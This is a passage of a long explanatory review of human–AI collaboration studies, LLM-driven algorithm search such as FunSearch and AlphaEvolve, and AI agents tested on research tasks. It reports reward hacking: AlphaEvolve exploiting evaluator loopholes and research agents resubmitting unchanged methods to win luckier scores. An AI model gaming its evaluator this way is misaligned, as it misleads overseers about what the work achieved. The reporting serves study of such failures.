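People advised by the language model did about 11 percent better than the model deciding alone and about 15 percent better than people without it. They improved the results by noticing things the model sometimes missed. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the model kept counting them as stock in transit, so participants ordered more than it recommended. People did not improve the results when they could only give general guidance every four periods.

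On average, people working with a machine can outscore both people alone and the machine alone even if no individual gains from teamwork, for example if weak participants copy the machine and strong ones ignore it. To test whether individuals gained, Baek and colleagues compared how scores were distributed with and without the language model. Suppose 70 percent of people would score 0.5 or less using the better of their own decisions and the model's, but only 30 percent score that low when working with it. Then at least 40 percent must have gained from the collaboration. By this reasoning, at least 30 to 60 percent of participants gained, depending on the product, although the estimates are imprecise.

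The experiment covered only three products, and for one, the average person did slightly worse with the model than with the better of the two alternatives. The "person alone" also had an algorithm's help. Even so, the experiment shows that a person can improve on a machine that is slightly better than they are, at least when the person and the machine detect different problems.

### METR's trials with software developers

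METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run two randomised trials with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers submitted tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent interval 2 to 39 percent). Fortune reported that the developers had expected to be faster with AI, and according to Dubach (2026) they still believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster.

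That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took the original developers 18 percent less time, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. They took the new developers 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

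METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. AI would have saved the most time on these tasks, so the trial probably understates its benefit. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from joining. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR believes developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

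Both trials compared developers working with and without AI, but neither tested AI working alone. They therefore measure augmentation in working time but can't establish synergy or the human margin. The results don't show whether any time saved came from a developer correcting an agent's mistakes or from handing over a task the agent could have finished alone. Separate studies have tested research agents working alone, but not on these developers' tasks.

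### What short tasks cannot show

Most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn how the machine fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. A machine that is 90 percent accurate makes about three errors in 30 cases, and without feedback participants don't find out which cases those were. By contrast, the amateurs who won the first Freestyle chess tournament had prepared with more than 10,000 engine games.

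Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. Synergy averaged +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the machine explained its answers, the averages were further apart, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could account for these results.

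Experience might still only teach people to accept a better machine's answers. Berger and colleagues tracked learning from case to case in three studies, and participants grew to agree more with the better-performing AI when they had useful information about its reliability. Agreeing more would raise a negative human margin towards zero. To raise it above zero, people also have to recognise particular errors and know the right answer, and a new version of the tool may make different errors.

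The experiments also leave out much of what experts do. Researchers usually choose tasks with a clear measure of success that a person and a machine can each attempt alone, which excludes work that neither could do without the other. A single accuracy score also counts every error equally. In the example where overriding reduced the score from 90 to 88, the person would still be worth having if the five errors they corrected were missed cancers and the seven they introduced led only to extra scans.

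Years of using an AI tool could also weaken the skills that people need to catch errors. To test this, researchers would need to measure the same experts repeatedly, with and without the tool, and also measure the tool alone on the same work. METR's second trial shows one obstacle to this: experts who rely on a tool may refuse to work without it.

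## Language models that write algorithms, from 2023

In most experiments on people working with AI, a person reviewed the machine's answers one at a time. A program can review answers instead if someone can define exactly what makes an answer good. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a language model writes code and a scoring program, or evaluator, selects which versions to keep, much as in neural architecture search.

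### The loop on a small example

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. The online version is harder because each item must be placed before the next one arrives. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used the online version to test FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2023.

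People supplied a starting rule for choosing a bin, the code around that rule, and the evaluator. The starting rule was "best fit", which puts each item where it leaves the smallest gap. The evaluator packs test items according to the rule, rejects any invalid packing, and scores a valid one as minus the number of bins used.

Suppose each bin holds 10 units, and a new bin opens only when an item fits in none of the open ones. Items of 5, 6, 3, 4 and 2 units arrive in that order. The language model receives the code for best fit and outputs a version that puts each item in the bin with the smallest gap only if the item fills it exactly, and otherwise in the bin with the most room.

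| Item | Best fit | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bin 1 (5 left) | Bin 1 (5 left) |
| 6 | Bin 2 (4 left) | Bin 2 (4 left) |
| 3 | Bin 2 (1 left) | Bin 1 (2 left) |
| 4 | Bin 1 (1 left) | Bin 2 (0 left) |
| 2 | Bin 3 (8 left) | Bin 1 (0 left) |
| Score | −3 | −2 |

The proposed rule has the higher score, so it is more likely to appear in later prompts. A real evaluator combines the scores from many sets of items, because a rule can score well on a single set by chance.

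FunSearch builds each new prompt from two stored programs, usually good ones, and has the model write the next in the series. It keeps several separate populations of programs so the search doesn't converge too early on one idea. Periodically, it empties the worst half of the populations and restarts them with copies of programs from the others. The published results took about a million proposals from the model.

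Several of the rules FunSearch discovered work much like the one in the example. One subtracts the fourth power of the remaining gap from the score of the tightest bin, so a gap of 2 units lowers the score by 16 points and a gap of 20 lowers it by 160,000. On a standard set of test problems, best fit used 5.81 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 5.30 percent more than that minimum. The improvement was much larger on simulated problems with 100,000 items, where the excess fell from 3.79 to 0.03 percent.

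### First results in 2023

FunSearch's best-known result is on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest possible set of points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, each point is a list of eight numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a simple procedure that adds points in order of priority, and had the language model write the function that sets the priorities. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record.

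The researchers also used FunSearch to study how fast the largest cap sets grow as dimensions are added. Their size grows roughly like Cⁿ in n dimensions, and mathematicians knew that C was between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch's first discovery raised the lower limit to 2.2184. The researchers read the code it had written, noticed that the code treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and confirmed that the resulting set had a matching symmetry. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets and raised the limit to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the improvement came after the researchers had understood the first result and used it to narrow the search.

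*Eureka* (2023) applied a similar loop to reward functions, which tell a robot in training how well it is doing. Distance covered is a reasonable test of whether a robot can walk, but it gives little guidance to one that keeps falling over, so a training reward might also give credit for staying upright. People supplied Eureka with a description of the task, the code of the simulated environment and a fitness function for the final test. The language model wrote several candidate rewards, the fitness function scored the results, and feedback on the best one went into the next prompt. The paper's title claims "human-level reward design". The language model was now writing a scoring function too, the reward, but people still supplied the fitness function used to judge it.

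### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

FunSearch could change only one function of up to 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which can change whole files with hundreds of lines. The new system uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, and usually needs thousands of proposals instead of millions. It can also spend hours testing a candidate and optimize several scores at once.

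Stronger models improved the results, and so did the evolutionary loop. When Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same starting program every time, without the improvements found so far, results were worse on both tasks they tested.

One task was to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method for two 2 × 2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method that uses seven. Applied twice, it multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

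AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for methods of multiplying matrices, and improved it. To score each version of the program, the evaluator ran it from many random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it reached that number. The evaluator also rounded the numbers in each method to whole or half numbers, so that a method that worked only approximately would fail. After 15 successive changes to the code, the program found a method that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

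Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more for large matrices, because the method can be applied to blocks within blocks. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix takes five levels, which reduces the number of multiplications by about 10 percent, since (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90. A computer would not necessarily finish 10 percent sooner, because the count leaves out additions, and complex numbers take longer to multiply than real ones.

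Earlier methods with fewer than 49 multiplications either worked only in special number systems or could not be applied to blocks in this way. AlphaEvolve also improved the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

### Data centres and the training of Gemini

Google also used AlphaEvolve to assign computing jobs to machines in its data centres. This is bin packing with two kinds of space, processor time and memory. If a machine runs out of one, whatever remains of the other is wasted. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine the score

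−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to other objectives. A job that would take half of each resource scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On a machine where it would take 80 percent of the processor capacity and 20 percent of the memory, it scores −(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 4) = −5.25. The rule therefore avoids using up one resource while leaving the other idle.

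The evaluator was a simulator based on past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the rule on recent workloads not used in the search, and Google deployed it across all its data centres. They report that it recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources on average. Google chose the rule over a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that does one heavily used calculation, in this case a matrix multiplication in Gemini's training. The kernel has to cut large matrices into tiles that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tile size, and the evaluator timed the kernel on real chips. It ran 23 percent faster on average than with the rule experts had designed. The speedup cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent, and the work took days instead of months.

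Gemini models had thus written code that sped up the training of later Gemini models. This did not lead to rapid self-improvement because the kernel took up only about 5 percent of training time, judging by the 1 percent saved when it ran 23 percent faster. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that 5 percent. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and estimate that each round of such improvement takes months.

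These figures come from Google. Outsiders could check the matrix methods, which Google published, but could not measure its data centres. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* noted that AlphaEvolve was not available to researchers outside the company when it came out in May 2025.

### Mathematicians as users

Terence Tao of UCLA and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made its first mathematical discoveries. They then worked with Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind on a larger test with 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought a specialist could have found any single improvement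 in a few months, but his team took a day or two for each, often in fields where they were not experts.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited flaws in the evaluator, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a problem asks for a curve that never falls below zero but the evaluator checks only 1,000 points, the search may find a curve that dips below zero between those points and scores better than any valid answer. The mathematicians noticed such loopholes and concluded that evaluators need careful design.

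A correct evaluator can also give too little guidance. One problem is to find how many identical cylinders can all touch one another. A score that counts touching cylinders does not improve when two of them move closer without touching. The mathematicians used the distances between cylinders instead, and the search ran faster and produced better results.

AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one experiment, the mathematicians asked it for small Nikodym sets in a plane with q² points. A Nikodym set is a set of points that satisfies a condition about lines. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q points. The mathematicians then told it that a set leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, without explaining how to build one, and it found several.

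People and AI systems shared the work of explaining the results. In one series of problems, the mathematicians looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. Each coordinate in the space was a whole number from 0 to p − 1, for a prime p. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that uses 53 of the 125 points when p is 5. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived a general formula for the construction's size and proved it. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. In four and five dimensions, the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

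AlphaEvolve's construction for Nikodym sets in three dimensions was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily. The mathematicians simplified it by hand and found a better construction, which led to a separate paper by Tao.

People can also recognise results that the evaluator doesn't measure. In October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg, who had worked on FunSearch, asked Wagner to run AlphaEvolve on a problem about the ways of ordering n objects. He and four other mathematicians wanted to maximise a measure of complexity. The resulting program had about 50 lines, but Ellenberg realised that it shrank to about five when n was a power of 2. The team studied those cases and found hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of a cube. Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine that they hadn't asked AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes.

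These accounts probably overstate how reliable AlphaEvolve is in everyday use. Georgiev and colleagues reported every problem they tried, but Tao warned that AI successes in mathematics are scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures".

### A machine-discovered learning rule

The same approach can work on learning itself. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and follows a rule to change its behaviour based on the rewards it gets. People designed this rule for systems such as AlphaGo. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues used a program to discover such a rule.

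In this search, programs learned to play games with the current version of the rule, and the system adjusted the rule so that the programs it trained would score higher. The system did not use a language model. *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the discovered rule beat human-designed rules on Atari video games. It scored 13.86, the average of the middle half of its results, on a scale where a human tester scores 1. The rule also worked on games not used to discover it, and a version developed on a wider variety of environments did even better.

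People chose the games and built the system that searched for the rule, but they had little work to do on the evaluator because the games already had scores. The result was harder to explain than FunSearch's because the rule is a neural network instead of readable code. Oh and colleagues found that the rule makes the learning program predict things like large upcoming rewards, which only partly explains why it works.

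### Later systems

By 2026, researchers outside Google could use tools similar to AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. The comparison is rough because CodeEvolve's developers could not run AlphaEvolve under the same conditions.

People still set up the loop in much the same way. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns calculations on encrypted data, a programmer supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator. Other systems do more of the work around the search. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia, a DeepMind system, produced several mathematics papers with minimal human intervention.

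### Is the evaluator the lasting human part?

| Work | Who chose the problem | Who supplied the main evaluator | What exposed bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Researchers | Researchers | Automatic checks for invalid answers |
| Eureka | Researchers | Researchers | The fitness function |
| AlphaEvolve in mathematics | Mathematicians | Mathematicians and Google researchers | Mathematicians, who noticed loopholes |
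| AlphaEvolve at Google | Google's engineers and researchers | Google's engineers and researchers | New test data and expert review |
| Discovered learning rule | Researchers | The games' own scores | Tests on other games |

In every row, people decided what the search should achieve, but they may not keep the job of writing evaluators, because models already write some of them. Eureka's language model wrote the rewards for training, and AlphaEvolve lets a language model grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. Using models in these ways can introduce new flaws. Some of the loopholes that Georgiev and colleagues found came from unreliable answers by cheap language models.

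A model that writes evaluators still needs some standard for judging them. In Eureka, people provided that standard as code, but a more capable model might need only a sentence and a few examples. Programming the evaluator would then be another building task that machines could take over. People would keep the principal's job of deciding what is worth measuring, at least as long as the results are meant to serve human purposes.

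That decision can take a lot of work. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, because mathematical problems tend to have exact definitions. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, spent many months finding constraints they had not thought to state and scores that led to valid solutions. They often knew what they wanted only after seeing what the system produced. A model could help by suggesting missing constraints, but it would still have to learn which ones the experts cared about.

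Human knowledge helped through the mathematicians' hints as well as the evaluator. The hints could also be automated. AlphaEvolve can write and improve some of its own instructions, and its results on matrix multiplication were worse when the researchers turned this feature off.

Many problems have no quick way to evaluate proposals. If a person had needed ten minutes to judge each of FunSearch's million proposals, judging them all would have taken more than 80 years of full-time work. Even 5,000 proposals would take about five months. Novikov and colleagues consider the need for an automated evaluator AlphaEvolve's main limitation, since much of natural science depends on experiments that nobody can simulate or automate.

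People then have to judge the results themselves, and there are far fewer attempts to judge. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to work on a question about an optimisation method, which had been open for 42 years. ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs with some useful steps. Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he told Quanta Magazine. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours over three days, and the full result a few days later.

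Lean could take over much of this checking as AI systems get better at translating proofs into it. A mathematician would still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean only checks that the proof is correct for the statement as written.

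## AI agents tested on AI research, 2024 to 2026

Ernest Ryu's work with ChatGPT was slow because he had to check every attempted proof himself. A program can score some AI research tasks in minutes, such as making training code run faster, but others need an expert's judgment. Since 2024, researchers have tested AI research agents, which plan, code and run experiments over many steps, on both kinds of task.

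### Short and long time limits

METR's RE-Bench (2024) was an early direct comparison between AI agents and human experts. It has seven machine learning engineering problems, each with a weak working solution and a program that scores improvements to it. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

With a total of two hours for each problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. An agent can write and test code while a person is still reading the problem, but the agents of 2024 gained much less than people did from extra time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the same pattern in tests of that period. It also reports that on a subset of PaperBench, which tests the ability to replicate machine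 learning papers from scratch, the best agent of early 2025 scored 27 percent and people scored 41 percent.

In July 2026, METR found something similar when it counted money instead of hours. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind past improvements. Both methods put the human work at about 16 hours for each 1 percent speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

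Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026 and could each spend up to $10,000 per run. METR calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. People would achieve a speedup of about 1.3 percent for $3,300, so even the best agent was cheaper than people only for small gains. METR considers the estimate of human costs very uncertain. The record was also hard to beat because volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

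### Tasks with a score to improve

Agents have done much better where the starting code leaves more room for improvement. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

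Anthropic warns against concluding that Claude can make its real training runs 52 times faster, because the possible speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program is. The comparison with a person on the same program is more informative, but it does not measure how far someone would get in a week. That matters because the experts in RE-Bench kept improving with more time. Still, a person working on this program would have to find another thirteenfold speedup to catch up with Claude.

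Anthropic also had agents work on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 percent, a method that reached 75 percent would close three-quarters of the gap. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of it in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. Their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and the scoring.

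### Ten alignment failures

The largest comparison of this kind concerns unwanted behaviours in language models, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods to reduce ten such behaviours. For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a small model.

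Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If training raises a model's score from 0.60 to 0.80, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which favours methods that help on every benchmark. Shares of 0.8 and 0.2 have a geometric mean of 0.4, but the mean is 0 if any share is 0. A method also failed if it significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

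The agents improved the models on all ten failures, and their leading methods also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, however, no human idea both passed the performance check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours.

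Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers could not see their results and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also exaggerated because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If all the methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest of 150 scores would be about five points too high on average. The highest of four scores, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would be about two points too high. The study may also have missed the strongest researchers, who have more time and resources at the leading AI companies.

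A second experiment came closer to measuring how much people contribute. In 30 new runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so a person who supplied only a starting idea added little or nothing. But in every run the agents could also read a survey of published research, nearly all of it presumably by people. When the researchers removed that survey in a single test run, the score fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that the agents relied on earlier human work even when they didn't need a new idea from a person.

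As with AlphaEvolve, a fixed score encouraged shortcuts. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result.

### Two questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research without a numerical score to improve. The researchers took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables of numbers was built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own operating costs and a separate budget for GPUs. The original authors then reviewed its papers as they would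 conference submissions.

They rejected both, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for a software bug and other practical matters. Twelve collaborators had made predictions beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

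The agents' first ideas were not the problem either, since both reviewers found them reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The trouble began when those ideas ran into difficulty:

- **Giving up too early.** The agent working on data detection rejected six approaches within 14 hours, after weak tests, and never tried a new one in the remaining time. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".
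- **Exploring too little.** The other agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- **Responding poorly to criticism.** An AI reviewer that the agents could consult never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the research.
- **Misjudging resources.** Both left more than half of their operating budget unspent, even though their papers did not meet their own standard.
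- **Losing track of instructions.** Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days, but it also failed to make a novel contribution. The poor results were therefore not limited to one model or one piece of software.

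The sample was only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclosed this and released both the reviews and the logs from the research question that had since become public.

### Why one model produced such different results

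The agents in both studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a weaker model can't explain the failure on open questions. The difference in feedback explains it better. Chen's agents received a score for each method and could see at once whether it beat everything they had tried before. Kirgis's agents received written criticism and had to decide which objections were fatal and whether to start again.

The standards also differed. Chen's agents had to beat an idea that someone had developed in a day and could not revise, while Kirgis's had to satisfy experts who had spent months on the question. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days and starting point, so Kirgis's study shows that the agents fell short of publishable work, but not that a person would have done better.

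A reliable AI reviewer could narrow the difference between the two kinds of task by giving agents a score for open-ended research. The AI reviewers in Kirgis's study raised many of the experts' objections, but treated the fatal ones much like the minor ones. It is also unclear whether they could recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

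Human reviewers have trouble judging research ideas in advance too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an experiment in which reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas, but less feasible. After experts carried out both sets of ideas, the model's advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the projects based on the researchers' ideas.

A larger test of open-ended work, *Into the Unknown* (2026), asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that none of the 135 submissions passed all three stages of grading, and only 21 passed the first, which checked, among other things, whether the reported numbers matched the recorded results. The grading was strict, and a submission failed a stage if it missed a single counted criterion. An AI model did the grading,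 and the pass rate is harder to interpret because no human papers were graded the same way.

A task can also be hard for agents even when the right answer is known. Anthropic reports that agents learned to reproduce published results almost perfectly on CORE-Bench, which supplies the original code and data. But on PRBench, no agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish. Agents seem to need clear directions as well as a clear way to check the result.

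### Time horizons and where they stop working

The most widely used measure of progress combines many tasks with clear answers. METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes people with the relevant expertise, not how long the model works on it. METR timed people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran the models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results. The curve has the form

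p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 percent success and 27 minutes for 80 percent. On a logistic curve through those two points (β = 0.585), Opus 4.5 would complete about 71 percent of one-hour tasks and 30 percent of 20-hour tasks. A five-hour horizon therefore means the model would finish about half of five-hour tasks, so someone who hands one over can't count on getting it back finished.

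According to Anthropic's account of METR's figures, the horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Measuring it accurately requires enough tasks that the model fails, and these are running out. In version 1.1 of the test, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had nearly saturated the larger set as well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

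Equal increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as those taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

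The measure is also a poor guide to less tidy work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in such work. OpenAI's tasks and success criteria differ from METR's, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a success rate below half on tasks of a few hours is hard to reconcile with a 16-hour horizon unless real research is much harder for agents than METR's original tasks.

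### Tests of research judgment

METR responded to these problems in November 2026 with a new set of tests, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did particularly badly at designing new AI evaluations, which requires deciding what is worth measuring, the principal's job. METR's staff did not consider a single one of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

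Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of judgment, the choice of what to do next in a research session. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the earlier Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Neither set is a random sample of research decisions, so the overall rate is unknown.

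*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for AI judgment. It tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent ran every experiment, whether a model or a person had designed it, so programming skill made little difference. For comparison, twenty-four experts worked on eight AI research problems, with at least two experts per problem. They could not use AI to plan or interpret experiments.

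Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing experts and AI models needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 GPU-hours and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best expert on each problem, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs. This comparison is more demanding than Chen's because the experts could learn from their results and the model's average performance had to beat that of the best expert.

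Since December 2025, the multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring the computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The number of experiments models need to reach a good result is therefore falling much faster than the quality of their results is rising. TasteVal's problems were fixed in advance and quick to check, so even its strongest result does not show that a model can choose a good problem.

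### A person with an agent against an agent alone

Most of these studies compare agents with people working without one, rather than with people who can also use an agent. *AppSci-Bench*, published in November 2026, comes closer to the second comparison. Its tasks involve building AI agents for business uses. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The benchmark's own agent ran on the same model without human help.

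The agent scored below the stronger human attempt on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either person. This hints at a human advantage, but the comparison favours the people by using the better of two human attempts, and favours the agent by leaving failed builds out of its average. When both human attempts are counted, neither side was consistently ahead. The people and the agent also tended to do well and badly on the same tasks, with a correlation of about 0.81.

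## Who does what inside AI laboratories, 2025 and 2026

Tests of research agents show what the agents can do on assigned tasks, but not how much real work AI companies give them. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some records of the code AI writes for them, the research it leads and how often people step in. The companies choose what to publish and use their own models for much of the measurement.

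### What a share of code counts

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have estimated 90 percent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure may be slightly low, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude writes, and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

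The share of a laboratory's code that Claude writes does not measure how much of the research it does. The figure leaves out deciding which experiments to run and working out what the results mean, so Claude could write all of the code while people still made every research decision. It also counts every line equally, so a one-line change that rescues a training run counts for less than a thousand lines of an internal dashboard. Code that an engineer specified and checked still counts as Claude's.

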